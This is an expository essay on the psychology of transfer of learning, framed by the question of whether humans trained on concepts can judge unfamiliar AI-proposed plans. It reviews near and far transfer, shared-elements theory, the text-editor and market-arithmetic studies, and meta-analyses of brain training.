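# Limits of transfer from trained concepts to novel judgment tasks

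## What transfer of learning is and how its distance is measured

Transfer of learning is the effect of learning one task on performance at a different task. Someone who can drive a car learns to drive a truck more quickly, and schools teach mathematics partly in the hope that it will help with physics. Psychologists have run experiments on transfer for more than a century. Transfer happens, but much less often than teachers and trainers hope.

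AI systems can propose plans that the people who must approve them cannot judge unaided, sometimes because a plan relies on a concept those people never learned. Teaching them the concept through chosen examples might help them judge new plans. No known experiment tests this from start to finish. The existing evidence comes from other kinds of training and testing, and its weight depends on how far those are from reviewing a plan, so it helps to define that distance precisely.

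### Near, far and negative transfer

All learning involves a little transfer, because people always use a skill in circumstances somewhat different from those in which they learned it. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, therefore keep the word for cases that nobody would call ordinary learning. For example, a student who gets the grammar right on an English test shows transfer by also getting it right in everyday speech. The English lessons are the source task (the one a person trained on) and everyday speech is the target task (the different one on which researchers look for an effect). Getting better at the source task itself is only a practice effect. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, on computerised brain training for healthy older people, calls the distinction between practice effects and transfer a key concern and the one that researchers most often overlook.

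Near transfer is transfer to a task that closely resembles the trained one, as when a mechanic repairs a new car model with an engine much like the old one. Far transfer is transfer to a task that shares little with the trained one in surface features or setting. Perkins and Salomon's example is a chess player who has learned to take control of the centre of the board and applies the idea to politics or investment. Transfer can also be negative, when earlier learning makes people worse at the new task. For example, people learning a second language often carry over the word order of their first. Perkins and Salomon think negative transfer mostly causes trouble early on, since learners correct it with experience. But learners need to find out that they were wrong to correct it, and some jobs don't let them.

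Researchers call transfer "far" both when two subjects share almost nothing and when they look different but share an underlying structure. *Cognitive Training*, a critical review of attempts to raise general mental ability, gives the example of studying algebra to improve at Chinese. Algebra and Chinese have almost nothing in common, so a gain in Chinese would mean that algebra had improved general mental ability. Chess and politics differ just as much in their surface features, the visible details (such as topic and wording) that do not determine the right answer. But they can share a structural feature, a relation that does determine it. In both, for example, whoever holds a certain position can limit what everyone else can do. A chess player therefore has something specific to transfer, so algebra's failure to improve anyone's Chinese is weak evidence about whether a chess player can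 spot a contested centre in politics.

Near and far are also matters of degree, and Perkins and Salomon admit that the terms resist precise definition. Their example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move rings of different sizes among three pegs. Psychologists have rewritten it as a story about three monsters who pass crystal globes to one another under logically equivalent rules. Perkins and Salomon cannot say whether transfer between the two versions is near or far, because the structure is nearly identical but the surface details are completely different.

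The research literature has the same problem on a larger scale. Dinsmore (2014) cites a review of educational psychology studies from 2003 to 2009, many of which tested transfer without defining it. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* that a change of "context" still means different things in different fields. In research on memory for events, it means a different physical place (underwater or on land, in some well-known experiments). In research on brain training it usually means different test material, and in research on rule learning it can mean a changed rule.

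### A capacity, a procedure or a concept

What is supposed to carry over also matters. Brain training aims to improve a general capacity, such as working memory, the ability to hold information in mind despite distraction. Strictly speaking, nothing then moves from one task to another. As *An ecological theory of learning transfer in human activity* (2024) notes, the hypothesis is that practice strengthens the capacity, and performance should then improve on any task that uses it, whatever its content.

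A procedure applies more narrowly than a concept. A car driver's habits of steering and shifting gear work in a truck because the truck has a steering wheel and a gear shift, but they don't help in a canoe. A concept is a learned way of sorting cases or seeing a pattern that bears on a judgment. One example is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. A person can use it to judge exam marks, sports seasons and drug trials, provided they notice that it applies.

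These differences affect what a failed experiment can show. If twenty hours of memory drills leave reasoning scores unchanged, that is evidence against the idea that training transfers by strengthening a capacity. It is very weak evidence about whether people who have learned regression to the mean will recognise it in a new setting. Reviewers of AI plans would mainly need concepts, although a procedure such as a checklist might be enough for plans that always arrive in the same format.

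### Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions

At the end of the 1990s, psychologists still disagreed about whether far transfer occurs at all. Detterman wrote in 1993 that almost all reviewers agreed that little transfer occurs. Five years later, Halpern wrote that numerous studies had shown people applying critical thinking in new contexts. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued that such disputes had made little progress because the two sides were comparing "apples and oranges". The paper proposed nine dimensions for classifying any study. Three concern content, meaning what the person learned and how they must use it on the test. The other six concern context, meaning when and where the person learned it and has to use it.

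For example, in *Do the Effects of Working Memory Training Depend on Baseline Ability Level?* (Foster, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), 116 adults each completed 20 training sessions. One training task alternated simple arithmetic problems with letters, which participants recalled in order at the end. Later tests included measures of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. The table shows how far the reasoning tests are from the memory task on each dimension.

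| Dimension | What varies | From the memory task to the reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill (content) | A fixed procedure or a general principle | A practised routine, with some optional tips on strategy |
| Performance change (content) | Greater speed, greater accuracy or a different approach | Higher scores |
| Memory demands (content) | Whether people only carry out the skill, or must also recall it and recognise that it applies | Low: nobody has to notice that the training is relevant |
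| Knowledge domain (context) | The subject matter | Far: from letters and sums to reasoning problems |
| Physical context | The place | Near: research sessions both times |
| Temporal context | The time that has passed | Near: tests within the same study |
| Functional context | The purpose, such as study, work or play | Near: paid research tasks both times |
| Social context | Alone or with others | Near: alone both times |
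| Modality | The format, such as reading, talking or doing | Near: short test items both times |

Like others in their field, Foster and colleagues class transfer to fluid intelligence as far transfer, and they acknowledge that the field uses a greatly simplified version of Barnett and Ceci's scheme. Under the full scheme, this transfer is far in subject matter but near in the other five dimensions of context.

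*Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, gives the example of a student who learns basic genetics in a first-year course. Over the winter break, a relative asks the student how likely it is that an expected baby will have brown eyes. The subject matter is close and the lesson was only months ago, but the student is now at a family gathering instead of in a classroom, is talking instead of answering exam questions, and has a purpose unrelated to coursework. This is farther than the step from memory drills to reasoning tests in some respects but not in others. Barnett and Ceci's scheme describes distance with nine separate entries and has no rule for weighing them against each other.

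Barnett and Ceci call it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer because each study tests only one combination of settings on the nine dimensions. Even if every dimension had only two settings, there would be 512 combinations, and researchers have studied a small and uneven selection of them. An average over that selection mostly reflects which experiments were convenient to run. Barnett and Ceci concluded that the evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions, and that critical conditions for many key questions remain untested. Their objection is weaker against an average over studies with similar profiles, such as many trials of one kind of training with one kind of test.

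According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, Barnett and Ceci also used the content dimensions to predict that transfer is most likely when people apply a deep general principle to a specific task, when the two tasks have similar requirements, and when the new task puts little load on memory. The paper's memory course met all three conditions. Older adults learned how attention and memory work, along with strategies for linking names to faces. Afterwards they also got better at recalling names paired with occupations, a task they had not practised, while the control group did not. This fits the prediction, but the course taught principles and strategies together, so the result cannot show which of them transferred.

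A weakness of the scheme is that people can assign the distances after they know the results. *Transfer* compares two experiments on whether quizzes help students use what they have read. In one, students applied what they had learned about bat wings to a new aeroplane design. In the other, students failed to get from one idea in a textbook section on evolution to another in the same section. The review explains the difference by calling the first transfer near and the second far. That may well be right, since bats and aeroplanes both have wings, whereas the two ideas about evolution were different. But someone who had not seen the results could easily have ranked the distances the other way round. The scheme is therefore safer to use for designing a test than for explaining why a test failed.

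### Pretests, control groups and effect sizes

Researchers usually give people a pretest, train them, and then give them a posttest on tasks they have not practised. Foster and colleagues added a third round of tests halfway through training. Each round lasted two to three hours and covered eight abilities. They classed two of these as near transfer, four as in between and two as far. Even the near-transfer tests used new material. For example, one test asked people who had trained on remembering letters to remember line drawings instead, so familiarity with the letters could not raise their scores.

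Transfer can be tested only after training has succeeded. *An ecological theory of learning transfer in human activity* criticises some well-known experiments because their participants saw a principle once, in a single problem, and then had to use it in another. People who have barely learned a principle are unlikely to apply it to a new problem.

People tend to do better the second time they take a test, so a rise from pretest to posttest is weak evidence by itself that training worked. Researchers can subtract that gain by using a passive control group, which takes both tests and does nothing in between. However, people who have trained for 20 sessions may also expect to improve and try harder. An active control group spends the same period on a different, equally engaging activity to match expectation and effort. In Foster and colleagues' study, the active controls searched grids of Es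 and Ts for a single F and reported which way it faced. The grids grew as the controls improved, and they earned the same bonuses as everyone else. The researchers chose this task because speed at visual search is unrelated to working memory.

The choice of control group can decide the result. Foster and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of working memory training in which far transfer appeared only in studies with passive controls. They suspect that expectations explain much of the difference. But active controls can also shrink the measured benefit of training, because the comparison activities may themselves help people. *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, a meta-analysis of trials in people with mild cognitive impairment, lists comparison activities that include health education, games and practice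 at everyday skills. Active controls are still the better test of whether a particular concept or skill carried over, because with passive controls any effect of enthusiasm is counted as an effect of the training.

To compare results across different tests, researchers convert them to an effect size, written *d* or *g*: the difference between two group averages, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. An effect size of 0.5 means that the averages lie half a standard deviation apart. When the target task has a natural count, such as the number of attempts someone needs, a more direct measure is the percentage saved:

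percentage savings = (baseline − transfer) / baseline × 100

Here "baseline" is the average for people who do the target task without prior training, and "transfer" is the average for people who have had it. A figure of zero means the training made no difference, and a negative figure means it did harm.

Using the wrong baseline can make a harder task look like negative transfer. LaFollette and colleagues had 241 people play a game in which they collected energy from suns and fought off zombies. In one version the colours and sizes always meant the same thing, and in the other their meanings changed every 50 moves. After five rounds half the players switched versions, and those who moved to the changing version did worse. Their scores may have dropped only because that version is harder. To show negative transfer, they would have to do worse than people who played the changing version with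 no training.

### A worked example: levers and a door

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that suit the savings formula well. It compares AI models with people on a puzzle called OpenLock, using human results that Edmonds and colleagues published in 2018. The player faces seven levers and a locked door. Each attempt consists of two lever moves followed by a try at the door. Three different sequences open the door, and the player has 30 attempts to find all three.

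The levers follow one of two hidden patterns. In the "common cause" pattern, one particular lever frees three others, and any of those three then opens the way to the door. In the "common effect" pattern, any of three levers frees one particular lever, which every solution must use second. Some of the levers do nothing. The positions, colours and labels change from one environment to the next while the pattern stays the same, so a player gains nothing from memorising "lower left, then upper left". Knowing the pattern narrows the search among the 42 ways to pick two different levers in order. A player who expects a common cause and has found the lever that frees others can keep it as the first move and vary only the second.

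People without prior training needed 20.66 attempts on average, while people who had already worked with the same pattern in a different environment needed 13.85, a saving of (20.66 − 13.85) / 20.66, or 33%. The standard deviations were 9.09 and 10.00, which average about 9.6, so the effect size is 6.81 / 9.6, or 0.71. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person with prior training would beat roughly three quarters of those without it. Prior training also cut the attempts needed for the first solution from 8.97 to 4.99, a saving of 44%, so people were using what they had learned before any success in the new environment had confirmed it.

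This is good evidence that people can carry an abstract structure to a case that looks different, but the 33% is less exact than it seems. Only 65% of the people without prior training found all three solutions, and because attempts were limited to 30, we don't know how many the others would have needed. More importantly, some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the game, such as knowing how a lever responds or what counts as an attempt. A group trained on the opposite pattern would separate this familiarity from knowledge of the pattern, much as an active control does, but Xiang and colleagues give no human figures for such a group.

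Savings measure how much earlier learning helped, so a strong performer can score low because it has little left to save. Gemini-3-Flash, one of four AI models tested, went from 9.08 attempts to 7.33 after receiving written solutions from an earlier environment, a saving of 19%. That is well below the human figure, yet the model needed about half as many attempts as people who had prior training. GPT-5.2 got slightly worse, with a saving of −10.5%, though that change could easily be chance. None of the models improved reliably on its first solution. The comparison is somewhat unequal, since the people had played an earlier environment themselves and the models had only read solutions from one.

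On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, the transfer distance in this experiment was small. People went from one set of levers to another in the same game, with the same goal and the same kinds of move. They also had constant feedback, since they could see whether each lever gave way, and a player with the wrong pattern in mind would find out within a few attempts.

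## Shared elements and why practice carries over only part of the way

People in the lever game did better in a new environment because it shared a pattern with the old one. According to the oldest account of transfer, practice on one task helps with another only as far as the two have something in common. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) proposed this in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* to oppose the doctrine of formal discipline, which held that hard subjects such as Latin and geometry strengthen the whole mind as exercise strengthens a muscle. Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, traces that doctrine back to Plato. If the doctrine were true, years of Latin would make a pupil better at law or business. Thorndike thought Latin makes French easier to learn simply because many French words resemble Latin ones.

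### The estimation experiments of 1901

Thorndike and Woodworth tested people on one task, trained them on a closely related one until they had clearly improved, and then repeated the first test. They chose related tasks because they thought it obvious that practice at noticing words would not help with mental arithmetic. In one experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they estimated areas again without learning the answers. With one exception, everyone had improved more on shapes like the training rectangles than on other shapes. Some people had not improved on the tests at all.

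The two psychologists then asked whether skill spreads even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 but 3.1 for an area of 42. The person had guessed each area only ten times, so this gap alone could be luck. But four of the six series of guesses contained far more large gaps between neighbouring sizes than chance would produce. The psychologists concluded that the mind is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations".

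Thorndike and Woodworth had only six subjects and no control group. The small sample is the bigger problem for estimating how much transfer is typical. The missing control group matters less, because gains from retaking a test would exaggerate transfer, not hide it.

Some of the practice did carry over, though. People sometimes judged a triangle by comparing it to a rectangle of known area that looked about as big. The one exception had noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it whatever the shape. So the "elements" two tasks share can be ideas or habits as well as visible features.

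Even a large improvement can be limited to the material practised. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes a later case in which a college student practised remembering strings of digits for more than a year and went from about seven digits to more than 70. The student knew many running times and used them to group the digits, so that 3591 became a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. When given strings of letters, the student could remember only about seven.

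### Counting the rules that two tasks share

Thorndike never said exactly what an element was. In the 1980s the psychologists Singley and Anderson broke skills down into condition-action rules, also called production rules, and treated each rule as one element. An example is "if the next correction is to delete a line, and the cursor is on that line, then press control-k". To predict transfer, a researcher writes out the rules for both tasks and counts how many of the target task's rules the person has already learned.

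Singley and Anderson tested this with students from a secretarial school who could type but had never used a text editor. The students spent three hours a day for six days using an editor to make changes marked on printed pages, with six changes per page. Two of the three editors, ED and EDT, were line editors, which show one line of text at a time and take typed commands. The third, Emacs, shows a whole page and lets the user move a cursor around it. Some students used one editor throughout, while others switched after two or four days.

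Students who began with ED needed 115 seconds per correction on their first day. Students who came to ED on the third day, after two days of EDT, needed 46 seconds. Those who had used ED all along needed 44. Singley and Anderson measured transfer as a share of what direct practice would have achieved:

percentage transfer = (beginners' time − switchers' time) / (beginners' time − non-switchers' time) × 100

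This gives (115 − 46) / (115 − 44), or 97%. The savings formula used for the lever game would give 60% for the same students, because it divides their gain by the beginners' whole time. Direct practice on ED saved only 62% by the same formula, so two days of EDT helped nearly as much as two days of ED.

The number of shared rules can be used to predict transfer. Suppose someone has learned task A, which has 10 rules, and moves to task B, which has 12, and the two tasks share 6 rules. The person already knows 6 of the 12 rules needed for task B, so the predicted transfer is 50%. The other four rules from task A don't help. If beginners take 100 seconds on task B and fully trained people take 40, this person should take 70, halfway between. Transfer can differ by direction, because someone moving from B to A already knows 6 of the 10 rules needed, which raises the prediction to 60%.

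The example assumes that people use every rule equally often, but Singley and Anderson weighted each rule by how often it is used. If people use each shared rule three times per correction and each new rule once, the prediction becomes 18/24, or 75%. If those frequencies are reversed, it falls to 25%.

For the text editors, Singley and Anderson focused on planning time, the pauses in which people worked out what to do, because typing hardly improved. The table compares their results with their own rule counts and with Taatgen's later model, which uses smaller elements.

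| What people were planning | Switch | Observed transfer | Predicted from shared rules | Predicted from smaller elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to the right line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| Moving to the right line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Moving to the right line | Line editor to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Changing the line | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
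| Changing the line | Line editor to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

The rule counts predict roughly the right order, with far more transfer between the two line editors than from either of them to Emacs. (A figure above 100% means switchers did slightly better than people who had never switched, which is probably noise.) But every prediction is too low, and the shared rules account for only about half of the transfer to Emacs. The true shortfall may be even larger, because Emacs was the fastest editor and the sessions had a fixed length, so people who used it from the start had completed many more corrections than the switchers had.

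### Smaller elements and farther transfer

Taatgen explains the shortfall by arguing that a whole rule is too big a unit. The rule for deleting a line differs across the three editors only in the keystroke, which is control-k in Emacs, a full stop and d in ED, and d in EDT. If the keystroke is part of the rule, a researcher has to count three different rules, although someone who has mastered one has very little left to learn.

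Taatgen breaks rules into steps that either compare two pieces of information or copy one from one place in the mind to another. The model allows 1,188 comparisons and 504 kinds of copying, and none of them refers to any particular content. The content, such as "control-k", sits in a separate slot for each task. With practice, steps that often follow one another join into larger units, which other tasks can reuse because they stay free of content until the last stage of learning.

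Counting and judging category membership use different facts but nearly the same loop. To count from 2 to 5, a person says the current number, recalls the next one, checks whether it is the last, and repeats. To decide whether a canary is an animal, a person can recall that a canary is a bird, check whether "bird" is the category in question, and then recall that a bird is an animal. Because the loops are so similar, practice at counting makes the category task quicker to learn in the simulation, which a count of whole rules would not predict.

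An arithmetic experiment that Elio published in 1986 found both sorts of transfer. People memorised a six-step procedure for rating water pollution, solved 50 problems with it and then switched to a new procedure. They were faster at unchanged steps than at changed ones. They also had a head start when every calculation was new. Taatgen attributes the head start to reused general units, though familiarity with the screen and the material could account for part of it.

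When Taatgen also used the model to simulate longer training on ED, the percentage that carried over to the other editors fell, because early practice builds general units and later practice builds rules that work only in ED. The evidence for this in people is limited. If it is right, someone who needs to handle unfamiliar cases may gain little from practicing familiar ones until they are perfect.

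The better fit should count for somewhat less because the editor results were nearly thirty years old when Taatgen built the model, and because the software rearranges the steps of a new task to overlap as much as possible with old ones. The same approach can reproduce gains from brain training, but many of those gains are themselves in dispute. In the model, the skills that transfer widely are routines, such as holding a target in mind and checking each item against it. Someone who reviews plans could apply that routine in a new field and still not know what a bad step looks like there.

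### Market arithmetic and school arithmetic

Two tasks can use the same mathematics but have few steps in common. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom also went to school, and 471 schoolchildren with no selling experience. Researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities from the working children, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15. They asked for the total and paid with a large note.

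Among 201 working children in Kolkata, between 95% and 98% got the arithmetic for each purchase right by the second try, mostly doing it in their heads. Yet on a standard school test, only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, and 54% could do two-digit subtraction. In Delhi, 400 working children did as well at their stalls, but only 15% passed the division test, compared with 56% of 200 schoolchildren of similar age.

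The schoolchildren had the opposite problem. In a pretend market in Delhi, 51% to 69% of them worked out each bill when they had pen and paper and no time limit. In a later round with a time limit and no paper, only 10% gave the right change. Banerjee and colleagues also wrote a word problem that should have been familiar to everyone, about a boy who takes 200 rupees to market and buys two vegetables. Without paper, 36% of working children solved it on the first attempt, compared with 1% of schoolchildren.

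The researchers tested several simpler explanations. Encouraging the working children, or starting them with market problems, tended to lower their stress without improving their scores on abstract subtraction. Rewards did not help the schoolchildren. Hints to round the numbers made no measurable difference to either group.

Many working children rounded, turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus another 43. Many schoolchildren wrote 24 × 8 as a column of eight 24s or made tally marks, which is too slow when serving a customer and makes mistakes likely. The working children also changed method as problems moved away from their stalls. For problems about an item they sold, 4% used pen and paper, compared with 41% for problems about two goods in unfamiliar units and 58% for sums with no story. They were replacing a method they had mastered with one they had not. We would expect this from the shared-elements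 account, because a child follows different steps to divide at a stall than on a worksheet, even though the operation is mathematically the same.

The study's title is too strong, however. Schoolchildren in Delhi got 96% of hypothetical market problems right when they had paper and unlimited time, while the working children averaged 76%. School arithmetic therefore carried over to market problems, but not to fast mental calculation. In the other direction, working children solved 72% of spoken addition and multiplication problems set in a concrete context, but 64% when the same numbers had no context, so the change of wording alone lowered their score by eight percentage points. The children were also not randomly assigned to markets or schools, and the schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead. The study shows a large gap between two kinds of performance in the same children, but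 it can't show that either kind of experience contributed nothing to the other.

### When an old method gets in the way

Counting shared rules cannot by itself account for negative transfer, because a count never falls below zero. Thorndike and Woodworth already thought that improving one ability could injure another. The best-known demonstration uses Luchins and Luchins's puzzles, in which people measure out an exact amount of water with three jars of different sizes. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. One group solved five puzzles in a row that could all be solved by this method.

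The next puzzle had jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. The National Research Council reports that on puzzles of this kind, 74% of the trained adults used the long method and 26% used the short one. All the adults who had not done the five training puzzles used the short one. Results for children were similar: 72% of the trained group and 1% of the untrained group used the long method.

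Rule-based theories can accommodate this by adding competition. When several rules fit a situation, the most practised one has an advantage, and the practised rule fitted all the puzzles behind these percentages. No trained adult and only 4% of the trained children failed to solve them. The long method wasted effort but gave the right answer, so people had no mistake to learn from. On one other puzzle in the series, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method failed and only the short one (28 − 3) worked. The percentages combine results from before and after that puzzle, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's approach. Perkins and Salomon's view that learners soon correct negative transfer depends on learners meeting such failures.

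### Detterman's case against transfer

In 1993 the psychologist Detterman used this record to argue that worthwhile transfer is rare. He argued that most experiments fail to find it, and that many apparent successes involve nearly identical tasks or an experimenter who more or less tells people to use what they have just learned. An experiment that prompts people this way doesn't show that they would have made the connection themselves. Detterman's advice, which Econlib (2011) quotes, is to teach people exactly what they need to know. One reader there asked what to do when no established procedure exists, as with inventing new economic theory. Anyone who has to judge an unfamiliar plan faces a similar problem, because nobody can teach the exact case beforehand.

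The main reply is that people use old knowledge in new settings all day. *An ecological theory of learning transfer in human activity* calls it inconceivable that transfer does not exist, since we would otherwise have to learn afresh after every small change in circumstances. *Transfer: Training for Performance*, a National Research Council chapter on training for jobs, adds that people take successful transfer for granted. Only failures seem to need explaining, and nobody remarks on it when someone who has always renamed files by typing a command finds the "rename" option in a menu.

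This reply refutes the claim that transfer never happens, but Detterman does not need a claim that strong. Everyday transfer is mostly between similar tasks and draws on years of experience, whereas Detterman disputes that a course in one thing will noticeably improve performance at something quite different. The editor experiment supports an intermediate position. A few days with a line editor gave people around 60% of the planning benefit of direct practice with Emacs, which is not negligible, but all three programs were for correcting text. Some of the famous failures to transfer are also weaker evidence than Detterman's argument requires, because the participants had barely learned the principle and many had not noticed that it applied.

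### Naming the elements before the result

The idea of shared elements has a well-known weakness. *Transfer: Training for Performance* points out that the reasoning is circular if a researcher first sees transfer and then decides which elements must have produced it. The problem goes back to 1901, when the habit of correcting low guesses was labeled the "identical element" only after the person who had it improved on every shape.

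A 1908 study shows how much freedom there is in deciding what counts as a shared element. Two groups of children practised throwing darts at a target under 12 inches of water, and one group also learned how water bends light. Both did equally well until the target was moved to a depth of 4 inches, when the group that knew about refraction did much better. A critic could say that understanding the principle mattered more than shared elements, since both groups had practised the same throws, but a defender could explain the same result by counting the principle as a shared element.

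*Transfer: Training for Performance* compares two experiments with opposite results. In one, people who spoke both English and German said a sentence 12 times, each time as fast as they could, and then said it in the other language. They were immediately just as fast, although the mouth movements were completely different. In the other, people solved sums such as A + 2 = C nearly 500 times a session for 12 sessions. By the end, each extra step through the alphabet added only 45 milliseconds to their answer time, compared with 486 at first. With ten new letters, the added time rose almost to its original level. A plausible explanation is that the speakers had practised a meaning that both languages share, while the others had memorised answers about particular letters. But someone who knew only the two tasks might well have guessed that the second would transfer better, since its instructions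 had not changed.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by listing the elements before they measure transfer. Singley and Anderson based their rules on an analysis of text editing that other researchers had published in 1983. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) went further and predicted training time from a model of this kind. Its experiment used two screen editors that differed only in whether the user gave the command or the object first, and the predictions held up. The theory could have failed these tests, and the rule counts did partly fail with Emacs.

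Even a correct list of shared elements may not lead to the best training. *An ecological theory of learning transfer in human activity* cites studies in which making the training less like the target task improved transfer, which would not happen if transfer depended only on how much the two tasks have in common. The paper argues that transfer depends on practising the parts of the task that are both necessary and hard for the learner. For a student pilot, these include how the aircraft responds in the air, but not the colour of the fuselage.

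Text editing also suits this method unusually well, because the instructions are complete and every action is a keystroke. The steps in judging a plan are much harder to write out. The rules also start from things that a person can already recognise. *An ecological theory of learning transfer in human activity* notes that they do not explain how a pilot learns to see that an approach is too high, or how a radiologist learns to see patterns in a scan. Someone who learns a new concept in order to judge plans faces the same difficulty, because the rule "If the plan contains this pattern, then question it" is easy to state, but nearly all of the learning lies in being able to see the pattern.

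## Brain training and other attempts to raise general mental ability

If training could improve an ability that all tasks use, nobody would have to work out which elements two tasks share. A person with a better memory and a quicker mind should judge every kind of plan somewhat better, including plans that rely on concepts they were never taught. Brain training is the best-known attempt to improve such general abilities. It is a multi-billion-dollar industry, and researchers have tested it and similar programmes in hundreds of experiments.

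### Why practice at remembering might improve reasoning

The case for brain training starts from the finding that people who can hold more in working memory tend to do better on reasoning tests, at school and at work. Advocates infer that working memory limits what people can do. For example, someone who has forgotten the first step of an argument by the time they reach the third can't tell whether the conclusion follows. Advocates also suppose that hard practice enlarges working memory. If they are right, training should help with every task that working memory limits, including tasks the person has never practised. Some programmes train mental speed instead, based on the same reasoning.

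Good memory and good reasoning may go together because both depend on something else, in which case improving one would leave the other unchanged. Practice may also teach only tricks for the practised task. One student who learned to remember more than 70 digits, for example, got no better at remembering letters.

In many experiments, people train on a task called n-back. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* describes a version in which the player watches a three-by-three grid, and each second a square appears in one of the nine positions. In 2-back, the player presses the space bar whenever the square is where it was two steps earlier. If the positions are numbered from 1 to 9 and the squares appear at 4, 7, 4, 1, 4, 4, the player should press at the third and fifth squares. The sixth is easy to get wrong because it repeats the position from one step earlier, but the position two steps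 earlier was 1. Within a second, the player has to compare the new position with the older of the last two and then forget that older one. Training programmes usually go on to 3-back and beyond as the player improves.

Someone who pressed the bar every time would catch every match, so the score also has to take account of false alarms:

d′ = z(share of matches caught) − z(share of non-matches pressed)

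Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In a block of 60 squares with 12 matches, a player might catch 9 of the 12 (75%) and press wrongly on 6 of the other 48 (12.5%). The score is then 0.67 − (−1.15), or 1.82. A player who guesses scores about zero.

In 2008, Jaeggi and colleagues concluded from an experiment with n-back training that people can raise their fluid intelligence without practising the intelligence test itself. Au and colleagues pooled the n-back studies in 2015 and estimated an average gain of 0.24 standard deviations in fluid intelligence. Other researchers who looked only at studies with active control groups found no gain.

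### What remains after two corrections

The most comprehensive summary is *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019). It pools the results of other meta-analyses (a second-order meta-analysis) and covers 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. The researchers built three statistical models. The first tests whether working memory training improves scores on other memory tests (near transfer), and the second tests whether it improves reasoning, language, mental speed and similar abilities (far transfer). The third extends the far-transfer analysis to video games, music lessons, chess lessons and exergames, which combine mental and physical exercise.

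Sala and colleagues made two corrections to each model. For one, they repeated the analysis using only studies with active control groups, to remove the effect of expectations. They counted a control group as active only if its activity was engaging and mentally demanding, so watching videos did not qualify.

The other correction is for publication bias. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results, and a small study usually gets a clearly positive result only if luck has exaggerated the effect. Small published studies will therefore tend to report larger effects than big ones. One way to correct for this is to fit a line through all the studies:

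effect size = a + b × standard error

The standard error measures a study's imprecision and shrinks as the study gets bigger, so *a* estimates the effect in an infinitely large study. Suppose the average effect is 0.35 in studies with a standard error of 0.3, and 0.15 in studies with a standard error of 0.1. The line through these points reaches 0.05 at a standard error of zero, so *a* is 0.05. This method can correct too much if small studies really have larger effects, perhaps because their trainers supervise people more closely.

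| Type of training and test | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory training, other memory tests (near) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working memory training, other abilities (far) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, other abilities (far) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Near transfer remains after both corrections, but the effect is small (0.19). With an effect of that size, the average trained person would score higher than about 58% of the control group. The near-transfer effect was much larger in schoolchildren without learning disabilities (0.49) than in adults (0.14). The far-transfer effect is small even before correction, and either correction alone removes most of it.

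Sala and colleagues doubt that even the near transfer reflects a larger working memory. People may simply have learned how to do a certain type of memory test. If the gain of 0.24 against active controls were a real increase in capacity, and each standard deviation of added capacity improved other abilities by half a standard deviation, far transfer should be about 0.12. The pooled estimate for working memory training with active controls is 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.07, so this version of the hypothesis looks false. A weaker version, in which added capacity helps only half as much, remains possible because it predicts 0.06, which is within the interval.

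Sala and colleagues go further and sum up far transfer as "a single number: zero", but their method doesn't support such an exact figure. When they found no good evidence of an effect, they generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero. As a result, the ten fully corrected estimates for different programmes and populations have a variance of only 0.00014, although chance alone should produce about 0.003. The uncorrected estimates, to which they did not apply this rule, average 0.04 with active controls and vary about as much as expected by chance.

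The true average effect could therefore be slightly above zero. Pooling all 134 samples with active controls gives an average effect of 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07. Even at the top of that range, training would move an average person only to about the 53rd percentile. All these figures come from tests given right after training, because few studies tested people again later.

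### Chess, music and school

Chess and music lessons are popular partly because many parents and teachers expect them to make children cleverer in general. In one analysis, music lessons had an average far-transfer effect of 0.19 across 36 samples, the largest of any programme included. In the 18 samples with active controls, the effect was 0.03. This suggests that much of the apparent benefit came from doing something new and exciting, which a different activity could also provide.

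There is much less evidence on chess. An earlier meta-analysis included 24 studies, but Sala and colleagues dropped 18 of them, mostly because they used questionnaires instead of tests, had no pretest, or let pupils choose whether to take chess. They added three others, and only three of the resulting nine had active controls. The average effect in those three was 0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.25, which is too wide to rule out a useful benefit.

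These studies tested whether lessons raise general ability or school results, not whether chess players can apply a particular idea, such as controlling the centre, to politics.

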